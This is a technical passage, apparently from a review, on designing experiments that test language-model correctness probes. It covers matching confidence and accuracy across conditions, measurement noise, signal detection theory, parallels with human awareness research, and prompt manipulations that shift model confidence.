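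The choice of weights matters here too, because weighting by the number of pairs would almost ignore most of the errors. The misleading questions have 48 errors and 48 × 12 = 576 pairs, while the other questions have 30 errors and 30 × 570 = 17,100 pairs. The misleading questions therefore get 62% of the weight if weighted by errors, but only 3% if weighted by pairs.

This only works for differences the researcher has thought of and labeled. Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from repeated attempts at the same question, which controls for everything about the question, including unlabeled topics and traps. Miglani and colleagues also subtracted each problem's average activations before fitting the probe, so the probe couldn't use differences between problems.

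*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that answers to the same question can still differ in confidence. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models, on mathematics and film actors, and kept one right and one wrong answer to each question. The model that gave the answers then judged whether each was correct, and Lu kept only pairs in which the model was fairly sure of both judgments.

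Lu used the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers as a direction for detecting correctness, then tested it on the other subject, using only answers the model had misjudged. In all eight tests, wrong answers the model had endorsed tended to score as more correct than right answers it had rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. So the direction followed the model's judgment when that judgment was wrong, even though every right answer was paired with a wrong answer to the same question.

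This result shows that matching questions is no substitute for matching confidence. The activations may still contain information about correctness, because Lu tested only cases where the model's judgment was wrong, and the evidence that led to the wrong judgment could also cause a probe to err. Matching output confidence may not be enough either. Lu also estimated separate directions for correctness and for the model's judgment. The judgment direction still carried over to the other subject more reliably than the correctness direction after Lu removed from the scores whatever the answer's probability and length could predict.

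Comparing answers to the same question also excludes cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because there is no right answer to compare it with. Wang's confident errors are an example, since all eight new samples agreed with the wrong answer. For these errors, the researcher has to match on topic and question type instead.

### Noise in the confidence measure

Two groups of answers can have equal measured confidence but different true confidence. Suppose right answers have higher average confidence than wrong ones, and the measure is noisy. Noise is more likely to have lowered the score of a low-scoring right answer than that of a wrong answer with the same score, so the right answer's true confidence is probably higher.

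Statisticians describe the noise with a reliability r, the share of the variation in measured confidence that comes from true confidence. If true confidence and noise are both normally distributed, with the same spread in each group, groups matched exactly on the measure still differ in average true confidence by

(1 − r) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages for all right and all wrong answers. With averages of 0.85 and 0.65 and a reliability of 0.7, the matched groups still differ by 0.06. Narrower bins don't reduce this.

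Even with eight samples, an answer that the model would repeat 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of appearing in all eight. Suppose a model has 500 answers that it would always repeat, 95% of them right, and 500 that it would repeat 90% of the time, 75% of them right. All of the first group and about 215 of the second would pass Wang's test. The less certain answers would make up 25% of the right answers that passed and 68% of the wrong ones. A probe that detected only the model's true confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, even though all these answers had the same measured confidence.

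Checking the confidence score inside the bin would not reveal this problem, because the score is the same for every answer and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Taking more samples reduces the problem. With 32 samples instead of eight, only about 17 of the less certain answers would pass, and the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.56. Researchers can also test other measures inside the bin, as Wang did. If noise explained all of the probe's lead there, the activations would have to reflect confidence much better than the token probabilities and P(True) do together. That is possible, but it assumes more than noise in the agreement measure alone.

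Token probabilities have no sampling noise, but averaging them over several wordings of the prompt should make them more reliable too.

Noise also affects other variables that researchers match on. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares failed solutions that one step made unrecoverable with those that the model could still have rescued at every point tested. The researchers matched them on the model's best chance of success, estimated by having it continue from several points in each solution. A true chance of 0.3 estimated from eight attempts has a standard error of 0.16, so many solutions could land in the wrong bin. After a regression that controlled for this chance and three other variables, an 8-billion-parameter model's probe still missed the unrecoverable failures 12.5 percentage points more often than the others, though some of that difference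 could come from the noise.

### Too few confident errors

Most confident answers are right, so a bin with thousands of confident answers can have few errors. When right answers far outnumber errors and the probe is at chance, the standard error of its AUROC is about 1/√(12n), where n is the number of errors. The 95% interval is then about ±0.18 with 10 errors, ±0.08 with 50 and ±0.03 with 400. If 98% of a model's confident answers are right, a researcher would need 20,000 of them to get 400 errors.

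Wang had this problem on TAT-QA, an easier set of financial questions. The models made only 44 to 74 confident errors, and for two of the three models the interval on the probe's lead over the best single confidence measure included zero. In one of Lu's tests on a multiple-choice benchmark, the model rejected only four correct answers. *Generalized coarsened confounding for causal effects*, a statistics paper, cites the related finding that bins of equal size don't guarantee stable estimates. For a probe, each bin should have enough errors, however many answers that takes.

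This is harder with better models because they make fewer errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC for confidence only when a model gives at least five right and five wrong answers, and two GPT-6 models made too few errors on a set of examination questions to qualify. Even with five errors, the interval around the AUROC would be about ±0.25.

Harder questions produce more errors, but the model may also be less confident about them. Misleading questions produce confident errors more efficiently, but adding them can create the content difference in the example above. A researcher who uses them also needs some that the model confidently gets right, so that each type of question has enough right and wrong answers to compare.

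## Equating accuracy by difficulty, and why keeping only correct answers is not enough

Binning and pairing make confidence equal while accuracy differs. The reverse comparison, between confident and uncertain answers of equal accuracy, requires more than discarding every wrong answer. Accuracy is then 100% in both groups, but uncertain correct answers tend to come from harder questions, so the model's performance capacity still differs between the groups. A probe could tell them apart by anything that correlates with difficulty.

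### Correct answers to easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and count its evidence as positive when it favors the right one. Hard questions produce evidence averaging 0.5 and easy ones 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right whenever the evidence is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69 on hard questions and Φ(1.5) = 0.93 on easy ones. The evidence behind its correct answers averages

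μ + φ(μ) / Φ(μ)

where μ is the average over all the answers and φ is the height of the normal curve.

| | Average evidence | Accuracy | Evidence for the chosen answer when right | Evidence for the chosen answer when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Easy questions | 1.5 | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 |

Discarding the wrong answers only narrows the gap in average evidence between easy and hard questions from 1 to 0.63. A probe that reads only the amount of evidence would still separate correct answers to easy questions from correct answers to hard ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

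Suppose the researcher mixes the two kinds of question in equal numbers and calls an answer confident if its evidence is above 1 or below −1. Easy questions make up 69% of the confident correct answers but 39% of the uncertain correct ones. If each correct answer is assigned the model's accuracy on that kind of question, the average is 86% in the confident group and 79% in the uncertain group.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

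Consciousness researchers take the same shortcut when they keep only correct trials and compare those on which people saw a target with those on which they didn't. In *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015) examine a mathematical correction for this comparison, which Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim proposed in 2009 after running an experiment. Participants had to find a small square of tilted lines in one of four quadrants, say where it was, and then say whether they had seen it or guessed. Their EEG differed between correct trials with awareness and correct trials without it.

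Lamy and colleagues realized that some of the unaware correct answers were lucky guesses. To remove them, they used a high threshold model, which assumes that people either process a target and answer correctly or don't process it at all and guess. Someone who processes the target on 20% of unaware trials, and has a one in four chance of guessing correctly on the rest, will be right on 40% of unaware trials, half of the time by luck. The calculation is the same as for the language model in the first section that knew a fifth of the answers.

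Under this model, a lucky guess should produce the same brain response as a wrong answer. Suppose the response averages 1.0 on unaware correct trials and 0.8 on unaware wrong ones. If half the correct trials are lucky guesses, which average 0.8, the other half must average 1.2. The researcher would then compare the aware trials with 1.2 rather than 1.0.

Morales, Chiang and Lau argue that the threshold model fits vision poorly. It can't explain why people sometimes report seeing the target but get its location wrong. In Lamy and colleagues' experiment, the rates of such errors were 11% and 3.9% for the two exposure times, while researchers usually put lapses such as blinks at no more than 1%. The model also predicts that as people become more willing to say "yes", their correct detections rise in a straight line with false alarms. In most visual experiments, the relationship is curved, as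 signal detection theory predicts.

They then simulated 10,000 trials, assuming that signal detection theory is right. Every trial produced an early brain response proportional to the evidence, and aware trials also produced a later one. A good correction would remove the early difference between aware and unaware trials and leave only the later response. The correction for lucky guesses barely reduced the early difference, and changing d′ or the criterion for awareness had little effect on this result. The correction had also left Lamy and colleagues' own findings almost unchanged.

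Suppose the evidence averages −0.5 for one stimulus and +0.5 for the other, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and people report awareness when the evidence is below −2 or above +2. The evidence for the chosen answer then averages 2.44 on aware correct trials, 0.86 on unaware correct trials and 0.61 on unaware wrong trials. Removing the supposed lucky guesses raises the 0.86 only to 1.09, because on unaware trials wrong answers have almost as much evidence behind them as correct ones.

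Morales, Chiang and Lau propose a correction that multiplies the brain response on unaware trials by the ratio of the average evidence on aware trials to that on unaware trials (about 2.8 in this example). It worked in their simulation, where they had made the brain response proportional to the evidence. They acknowledge that the correction would fail if awareness changed real brain activity in a nonlinear way, and they still consider it best to create conditions in which people perform equally well. The drawback is that awareness can then differ only slightly between conditions. In Lau and Passingham's experiment, reports of awareness differed by only about 10% between the two delays.

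The same caution applies to language models, because their activations may not grow in proportion to evidence. A threshold model might suit factual questions better than vision, since a language model may either have stored a fact or not. Morales, Chiang and Lau take no position on threshold models of memory, which have been more popular than those of vision.

### Sorting answers by the size of the error

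In *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals*, Lee, Yabuki and colleagues (2023) tried to match performance after collecting the data. They showed people displays of 172 small, drifting striped patches. Some displays had clear patches that moved less consistently, and others had noisy patches that moved more consistently. In one experiment, 29 people turned a dial to show the overall direction, then set the width of a bar around their answer. With a narrower bar, they gained more points if it covered the true direction and lost more if it didn't, so they set narrower bars when they were more confident.

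An adaptive procedure adjusted the displays to equate performance but didn't fully succeed. The spread of people's errors was 29.9 degrees with the noisiest patches, compared with 21.7 and 21.1 degrees in the other two conditions. Lee and colleagues therefore sorted the responses by size of error into eight bins, each 22.5 degrees wide, and compared the conditions within each bin. People set wider bars for the noisiest patches (F(1.28, 29.49) = 8.95, p = 0.003), and this difference did not vary reliably across the bins.

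This has the same weakness as keeping only correct answers. Responses in the same bin have similar errors, but they can come from conditions in which people's overall accuracy differs. If errors followed a normal curve with the spreads above, 55% of responses to the noisiest patches would fall within 22.5 degrees of the true direction, compared with 71% for the clearest patches. People who knew that the noisy patches were harder would set a wider bar for them in every bin, even if their confidence were unbiased.

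Lee and colleagues have better evidence for a bias. In their other experiment, 22 people judged whether the patches rotated clockwise or counterclockwise. This time d′ did not differ reliably between conditions (p = 0.24), but people were still less confident with the noisiest patches than with the two clearest kinds. In the dial experiment, a regression that accounted for each person's precision in each condition fitted the data better when it also included the type of display. But noisy patches are harder to see, so visibility could explain the difference in confidence.

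### Holding difficulty fixed

A better procedure is to fix the difficulty first and let confidence vary within it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, did this with four models that accept images. They wanted to know whether the logit difference behaves like the evidence in signal detection theory. In their contrast task, the model saw two patches of random noise side by side and said which had the higher contrast. For a stimulus of strength Δ, the contrasts were

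left = 0.28 − Δ/2, right = 0.28 + Δ/2

so the right-hand patch was the correct answer when Δ was positive, and a larger Δ in either direction made the task easier. In two other tasks, the model judged which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was more angular or more round.

Since these models have no noise from trial to trial, Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each strength and varied details that shouldn't affect the answer. They drew new noise for every contrast image, and in the other tasks they moved the shapes by up to six pixels. The images at each strength were equally difficult by design, but the model's logit difference varied between them.

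They then fitted a logistic regression that gave each level of difficulty its own baseline:

log odds of being right = aₖ + β × |LD|

where k is one of four bins of stimulus strength, aₖ is the baseline for that bin, and |LD| is the size of the logit difference. If the logit difference merely reflected how easy the images were, β would be close to zero. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 48,000 contrast images, it was 4.12, so each additional point of logit difference multiplied the odds of being right by about 60. The coefficients for size and shape were 1.46 and 1.97.

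The size of β depends on the scale of a model's logits, so it is a poor way to compare models. Gemma 3 12B had a coefficient of only 0.55 on the contrast task, but its logit difference predicted correctness about as well as Qwen's (AUROC 0.900 for Gemma and 0.907 for Qwen).

With only four bins, images in the same bin also still differ somewhat in strength. Easier images produce both larger logit differences and more correct answers, so some of the 4.12 could reflect difficulty, but difficulty is unlikely to explain most of it. For Qwen's contrast answers, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, and adding the logit difference raised this to 0.926.

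A researcher could test a probe with the same regression by adding the probe's score as a predictor alongside |LD| and checking whether the prediction improves. If the logit difference captured all of the model's evidence, the probe's score could not improve the prediction among images of equal strength.

However, this procedure alone does not match performance. Kumaran and colleagues found that confident answers are right more often than uncertain ones even when difficulty is fixed. For the easy questions in the earlier table, answers with evidence more than 1 away from zero are right 99% of the time, and the others are right 80% of the time. A probe that detects errors well should therefore score those two groups differently.

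Keeping only the correct answers is safer once difficulty is fixed, because the confident and uncertain answers then come from equally hard questions. But the evidence behind them still differs. Among correct answers to easy questions, it averages 2.01 for confident answers and 0.58 for uncertain ones. To change confidence without changing accuracy, the researcher has to change the condition, for example by rewording the prompt.

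### Opposite slopes for right and wrong answers

Signal detection theory also predicts that as questions get easier, confidence should rise for correct answers and fall for wrong ones. In the earlier table, evidence for the chosen answer rises from 1.01 on hard questions to 1.64 on easy ones when the model is right, but falls from 0.64 to 0.44 when it is wrong. An error on an easy question requires noise to outweigh strong evidence for the correct answer, and it usually does so only by a small margin. A plot of confidence against stimulus strength then has a rising line for correct answers and a falling line for errors, which researchers call the folded X-pattern.

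Qwen showed this pattern on all three image tasks. On the contrast task, the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of stimulus strength for right answers and fell by 1.11 for wrong ones. Both Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, gave similar results on the tasks where Kumaran and colleagues could test them. The exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the line for wrong answers was flat.

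Kumaran and colleagues then showed Qwen its contrast answers and told it to withhold any that it thought had less than a 60% chance of being right. The logit difference also predicted which answers Qwen withheld, and did so better than stimulus strength, with an AUROC of 0.840 against 0.796. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. The answers it kept were 99.95% correct, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld, so it was far more cautious than the instruction required.

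The full pattern disappeared on harder visual questions. Qwen and Gemini classified blurred computer-generated scenes by whether they contained a certain object, or by whether they contained equal numbers of two kinds of object. The logit difference still helped predict correctness, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 compared with using the amount of blur alone. But for wrong answers, the logit difference stayed roughly flat or rose slightly as the images became clearer.

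Kumaran and colleagues don't count this as evidence against their account. Blur removes information without favoring either answer, so the theory doesn't specify how the model's evidence should depend on it. Their argument is reasonable, but it limits the test to tasks where the experimenter already has a good measure of the evidence for each answer.

Other work suggests that the folded X-pattern is a weak test of what a confidence signal represents. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, show that someone with enough information about how easy a stimulus is should become more confident on easy trials even when wrong. In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, seven different rules for computing confidence all predicted the pattern. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation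 of Decision-Making*, found that it appears whether confidence comes from the same evidence as the decision or from a separate evaluation of it. A probe whose scores show the pattern could therefore be reading the evidence for the answer, even if the model has no separate process that monitors errors.

Kumaran and colleagues also can't tell whether the logit difference represents the probability of being right or only the raw strength of the evidence. They say that finding out would require varying the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. For a model that accepts images, an experimenter could adapt the method Samaha and colleagues used on people, which changed the contrast of the stripes and the noise together. If the logit difference increased while accuracy stayed the same, the experiment would also provide a pair of conditions matched for performance.

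### Estimating the difficulty of a text question

Text questions rarely have a number like Δ that sets their difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues got one by asking which of two cities has the larger population and using the ratio of the populations. Qwen was right on 61.8% of 50,000 pairs. At a similar ratio, answers with a larger logit difference were more likely to be right, and the two slopes again had opposite signs (+0.304 and −0.145). For Gemma 3, adding the exact ratio to the bins hardly changed the coefficient (0.1218 before and 0.1214 after), so coarse bins don't explain the effect there.

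But the population ratio predicted Qwen's individual choices poorly. Two cities with very different populations can still be a hard pair if the model has little information about either. Difficulty for the model can therefore still vary when the ratio is held constant, and some of what the logit difference adds could reflect that variation.

Researchers can also estimate a question's difficulty from its other features. For synthetic logic puzzles in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, prompt length and the number of proof steps predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686, not far below the 0.758 of a probe on the model's activations. Kazei used features such as a question's year, subject, length and keywords. A researcher can fit a regression from such features to correctness on one set of questions and use it to estimate difficulty on another, so that the answer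 to a question doesn't affect the estimate of its difficulty.

Another way to estimate a question's difficulty is to count how many other models get it right. This often gives too few distinct values. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test of Chinese fortune-telling rules, all six models got the same 45% of the questions right, and none got another 8% right. The count can't rank questions within either group. Questions that are hard for those models also may not be hard for the model under study.

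The most direct estimate of a question's difficulty is the model's success rate on it, but this is circular if it includes the answer being tested. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting every question right, and the researcher estimates difficulty from four attempts at each. A right answer raises its own question's score by 25 percentage points, so right answers come from questions that score 62.5% on average and wrong ones from questions that score 37.5%. These scores would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, although all the questions are equally hard. A probe compared with this baseline could look worthless even if it detected errors fairly well. The researcher can avoid this problem by leaving each answer out of its own question's score.

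Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, plotted confidence against a difficulty score that came from the same answers. They asked 87 people 60 questions about Japan and put the questions to GPT-4 87 times. Their score was

(share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is the share of questions someone truly knows under the threshold model. With four options, 40% correct gives 0.2, as in the earlier example. With 87 answers to each question, any one answer changes the share by only about a percentage point, so the circularity is slight here.

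In their results, people showed the folded X-pattern only partly, and GPT-4's pattern was distorted in ways that depended on the question format. On four-option questions, GPT-4 was more confident when wrong (99%) than when right (96%). But each format had only 20 questions, about five at each of four difficulty levels, so a few unusual questions could have produced the distortion.

Success rates from repeated samples of an unchanged prompt are also circular, because they depend on the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues' shape task was circular to a lesser degree, because they used each model's own answers to set the boundary between angular and round shapes. On a scale from square to circle, the boundary was at 0.73 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3, so the two models had different right answers for some shapes.

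Even a success rate that avoids these problems is noisy, so matching questions on it is subject to regression to the mean, just as matching answers on a noisy confidence measure is. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains how this misleads researchers who select participants or trials with no measured awareness, since some of them only appear unaware by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another, and the researcher picks questions from each set on which it scored 75%. If the score has a reliability of 0.5, the true success rate is expected to lie halfway between the score and the set's average, at 77.5% in the first set and 57.5% in the second. The researcher can detect this by selecting questions based on some attempts and measuring accuracy on new attempts at the same questions.

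Comparing two answers to the same question avoids having to estimate difficulty. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 such pairs. Token probabilities and features of the question did so in 52%. But in 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model took longer to reach the right answer than the wrong one. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs where the right answer took longer correctly, but only 52% of the rest, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer quickly.

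## Writing prompts that move confidence without accuracy, or the reverse

Researchers have made image-classifying networks more confident without making them more accurate, by copying experiments on people that raised signal and noise together. To do the same with a language model, an experimenter needs a change to the prompt that works like raising the contrast and noise of an image together.

### Image networks with matched accuracy

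Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained networks to classify images and to estimate the probability that each classification was right. They compared faint images with little noise to stronger, noisier ones. On handwritten digits, the networks classified about 55% of the images correctly in both conditions (guessing would give 10%), but they were more confident about the stronger images. The same happened with photographs of objects, and when the researchers superimposed two digits and raised the contrast of both.

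Webb and colleagues trained these networks' confidence output only to predict correctness, but it still came to ignore the evidence against the network's choice. They trace this bias largely to the training images, which varied in contrast. A language model learns from very different material, so we can't assume it has the same bias.

Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, offer an explanation that is easier to apply to language models. They describe an observer who has to choose between two stimuli but also considers other possibilities, k in all. If xⱼ is the evidence for possibility j, confidence in the chosen one, a, is

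c = exp(μxₐ) / Σⱼ exp(μxⱼ)

where μ is the observer's sensitivity and the sum runs over all k possibilities. With μ = 1, this is the softmax formula, with evidence in place of logits. Suppose only the two stimuli on offer have any evidence behind them, and the rest have zero:

| Evidence for the two stimuli | Confidence, k = 2 | Confidence, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

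When the observer considers only two possibilities, raising the evidence for both by 1 doesn't change confidence. With ten possibilities, the same increase for those two raises confidence from 0.41 to 0.57, because the other eight become less likely by comparison. In both cases the choice depends only on which of the two stimuli has more evidence, so accuracy stays the same.

Kozyra and colleagues tested this idea by training networks on two to ten digits. They fixed a low and a high noise level, then adjusted the contrast at each until the networks were right 55% of the time. Confidence was higher with high contrast and high noise, and the gap grew with the number of digits (t(216) = 2.85, p = 0.005).

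In a follow-up, they took networks trained on all ten digits, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained only the output layers on two to ten digits. Across accuracy levels from 55% to 75%, confidence averaged 0.62 with high positive evidence and 0.59 with low. The gap again grew with the number of digits. When they instead varied how many digits the image-processing layers were trained on, the gap shrank slightly with more digits if the output layers handled two digits, but grew if they handled six.

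Accuracy is hard to compare between networks with different numbers of digits, because 55% is close to guessing with two digits but halfway between guessing and perfection with ten. Kozyra and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at the halfway point for each network, which is 75% for two digits and 55% for ten, and the gap still grew. No experiment can match both raw accuracy and accuracy relative to guessing when the number of options differs, so questions for a language model should have the same number of options in both conditions.

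Researchers disagree about the cause of the bias. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* argues that people may not discount the evidence against their choice at all. In comparisons with a wider range of models, that account has usually fitted worse than models with extra noise in the confidence judgment or an added effect of visibility. An experimenter who only wants matched conditions doesn't need to know the cause, as long as confidence changes while accuracy stays the same.

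### The nearest results for language models

No published experiment seems to have deliberately matched a language model's accuracy across conditions while raising the evidence on both sides. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, came close by accident. They gave GPT-3.5 science questions with different kinds of text and asked how confident it was. The original text was the supporting passage from the dataset. The "coincidental" text gave the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. The conflicting text contradicted the original.

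| Text supplied | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 0.851 |
| Original | 84.1% | 0.943 |
| Coincidental | 85.4% | 0.835 |
| Conflicting | 57.2% | 0.827 |

One table contains a rough example of both the matched-accuracy and the matched-confidence design. The original and coincidental texts gave nearly the same accuracy, but stated confidence differed by 0.11. The coincidental and conflicting texts gave nearly the same confidence, but accuracy differed by 28 percentage points.

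Neither match is reliable. On trivia questions, the same model was right 87.9% of the time with the original text and 97.1% with the coincidental text, so the first match does not hold there. When Kim and colleagues measured confidence by token probabilities or repeated sampling, coincidental text tended to raise it much as the original text did. The difference may therefore appear only in the confidence the model states. Both texts also point to the right answer, so the model may have copied it rather than recalled it.

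### Choosing what to change

The closest text version of the human method is to give the model statements supporting each answer and vary their number. Doubling the number on both sides would probably change accuracy. Suppose each statement adds an amount of evidence to its side, drawn independently with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the model chooses the side with more total evidence. With m statements for the right answer and n for the wrong one, its accuracy is Φ((m − n) / √(m + n)).

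| Statements for the right and wrong answers | Accuracy | Average evidence for the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 67% | 3.5 |
| 6 and 4 | 74% | 6.5 |
| 4 and 3 | 65% | 4.6 |
| 11 and 9 | 67% | 12.0 |

Doubling the number of statements on each side raises accuracy because the variations in independent statements partly cancel out. Adding one statement to each side lowers it. Accuracy stays the same only if the gap between the sides grows in proportion to the square root of the total, as it does from 3 and 2 to 11 and 9. Real statements overlap, so these numbers are only a starting point.

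A model can also favor an answer because the prompt contains more text about it. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 39 statements about two animal communities. The ratio of good to bad actions was the same in both, with 18 good and 8 bad in one community and 9 good and 4 bad in the other. Most models chose a teammate from the larger community significantly more than half the time. An experimenter can guard against this by adding neutral statements to the shorter side until both answers have the same amount of text.

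With four answer options, the extra statements could support just two of them. If those two have logits of 2 and 1 and the others have 0, the favored option has a probability of 0.61. Adding 1 to both supported options' logits raises it to 0.68. The extra text may also steer the model away from the other two options, which would raise accuracy if the right answer is always one of the supported pair. The questions would then have to be harder to keep accuracy matched.

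Several other changes to a prompt might move confidence:

- **The source of the evidence.** Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that both contained the right answer but differed in credibility, detail, age or whether they described an experiment. Stated confidence was higher with the stronger passage, but accuracy did not always improve. This is a promising candidate because the two passages can be nearly identical.
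- **The model's own earlier answer.** *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models become more confident in an answer they have already given and stick to it even against contrary evidence. Showing the earlier answer in one condition and hiding it in the other might therefore change confidence and leave accuracy almost alone. In Tran's experiment, though, asking again lowered stated confidence and raised the probability of the answer, so the direction depends on the measure.
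- **Irrelevant text.** In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a passage about a different question lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.851 to 0.714. It also lowered accuracy from 67% to 53%, so the experimenter would have to use easier questions to compensate.
- **Tone.** An instruction to sound sure or cautious should change stated confidence, but it may leave output confidence where it was.

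Changing the wording of the answer options is riskier. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean toward answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and that the effect on accuracy depends on which errors the model was already making. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions. With one wording, a model gets 70% of each kind right, and with another it gets 50% of the "yes" questions and 90% of the "no" questions. Accuracy is 70% both times, but d′ is 1.05 with the first wording and 1.28 with the second. Experimenters should therefore compare accuracy separately for each correct answer.

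### From a pilot to a fixed pair of prompts

Once there is a candidate, five steps remain. Some are published practice, and others are proposals for adapting the image experiments to text.

1. Write two prompts that should produce different confidence. For text, this is a proposal.
2. Try both on a set of pilot questions, and record accuracy and every measure of confidence that the experiment will use. This is also a proposal.
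3. Adjust the difficulty in one condition until the two accuracies meet. Kozyra and colleagues did this by changing the contrast of their images, but doing it with text is a proposal.
4. Freeze the prompts. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, settled their prompts before running their experiments and did not change them afterward.
5. Check the match on new questions. Kozyra and colleagues tested their networks on images held out from training. Requiring a prompt pair to pass a fresh test of equal accuracy is a proposal.

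Step 3 needs something that the experimenter can change gradually. With statements for and against, this can be the difference between the number of statements on each side. If prompt A gives 74% accuracy, and prompt B gives 70% with a difference of two statements and 78% with a difference of four, the experimenter would next try a difference of three. In Kumaran and colleagues' question about which of two cities is larger, the experimenter could vary the ratio of the populations. Replacing some questions with easier or harder ones also works, but then the two conditions differ in content as well.

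Step 5 matters because a pilot can produce a match by chance. With 200 questions per condition and accuracy near 70%, the 95% interval on the difference is about ±9 points. If an experimenter tries 20 wordings, each on fresh questions, and every wording's true accuracy differs from the other condition's by 5 points, there is still a more than 80% chance that at least one will appear to match within a point. On a retest, that wording will miss by about 5 points on average.

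### How close the match has to be

Experimenters often call two conditions matched if a test finds no significant difference. Webb and colleagues did this, with p values of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.97 for accuracy in three kinds of network. But such a test can be weak even with many questions. With 1,000 separate questions per condition and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1000) = 0.0205

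so the 95% interval is about ±4 points. If the true difference were 4 points, the test would miss it about half the time.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference in accuracy is small. The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and accepts the match only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. (The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) With 1,000 separate questions per condition, this interval is ±3.4 points, so two prompts would fail even if their measured accuracies were identical. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true accuracies are equal, the experimenter would need about 4,000 questions per condition.

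Putting the same questions to the model under both prompts is much cheaper. Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, then contribute nothing to the difference. If a share d of the n questions changes between right and wrong, in equal numbers each way, the standard error is √(d/n). For 1,000 questions:

| Share of questions that change | 90% interval on the difference |
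|---|---|
| 42% (as if the answers were unrelated) | ±3.4 points |
| 20% | ±2.3 points |
| 10% | ±1.6 points |
| 5% | ±1.2 points |

Two prompts can produce the same overall accuracy even when the model gets different questions right under each. If 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, 5% of the questions may be harder for the model under one prompt and another 5% harder under the other. The experimenter should report the share of answers that switch and check whether the probe's result depends on those questions.

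Whether a difference is small enough depends on the result the experimenter hopes to interpret. If accuracy is 73% in one condition and 70% in the other, a probe that perfectly detected whether answers were right, and detected nothing else, would separate the conditions with an AUROC of 0.515. A 3-point difference is therefore small enough if the actual probe separates them with an AUROC of 0.60, but not if its AUROC is 0.52.

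In a confidence-matched design, the equivalence test applies to confidence instead of accuracy. The margin, like a caliper, should be in log odds.

### Making a model err on questions it can answer

Some prompts make a model wrongly answer questions that it otherwise gets right, sometimes with high confidence. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected such errors from small open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both studies first asked each trivia question directly, after three worked examples, and recorded the model's most probable answer and five randomly sampled ones. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six were right.

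In *HACK*, the models passed this test on about 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions, a harder set. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell between no right answers and six. The researchers then put the known questions to the models again under four kinds of prompt:

- instructions to be accurate and truthful
- questions in the voice of a particular persona, such as someone hesitant who asks for help
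- a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students called Alice and Bob who only need to pass a test
- ordinary requests, which human raters judged to be neutral

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used the Alice and Bob story and a request from a child with a school project.

Even the harmless prompts caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B's answer for Greenland's national animal changed from the polar bear to "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Error rates in *HACK* ranged from 4% to 6% on known TriviaQA questions and from 7% to 14% on known Natural Questions, depending on the model and the prompt.

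The researchers used three measures to decide which errors were confident: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, 9% to 43% of the errors in *HACK* counted as confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The range in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* was 10% to 40%.

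These errors are useful for a confidence-matched design, but they need further matching. One test of Mistral-7B counted an answer as certain if its first token had a probability above 0.5, so two "certain" answers can still differ widely in confidence. The experimenter would still have to sort such answers into narrow confidence bins or pair them by confidence.

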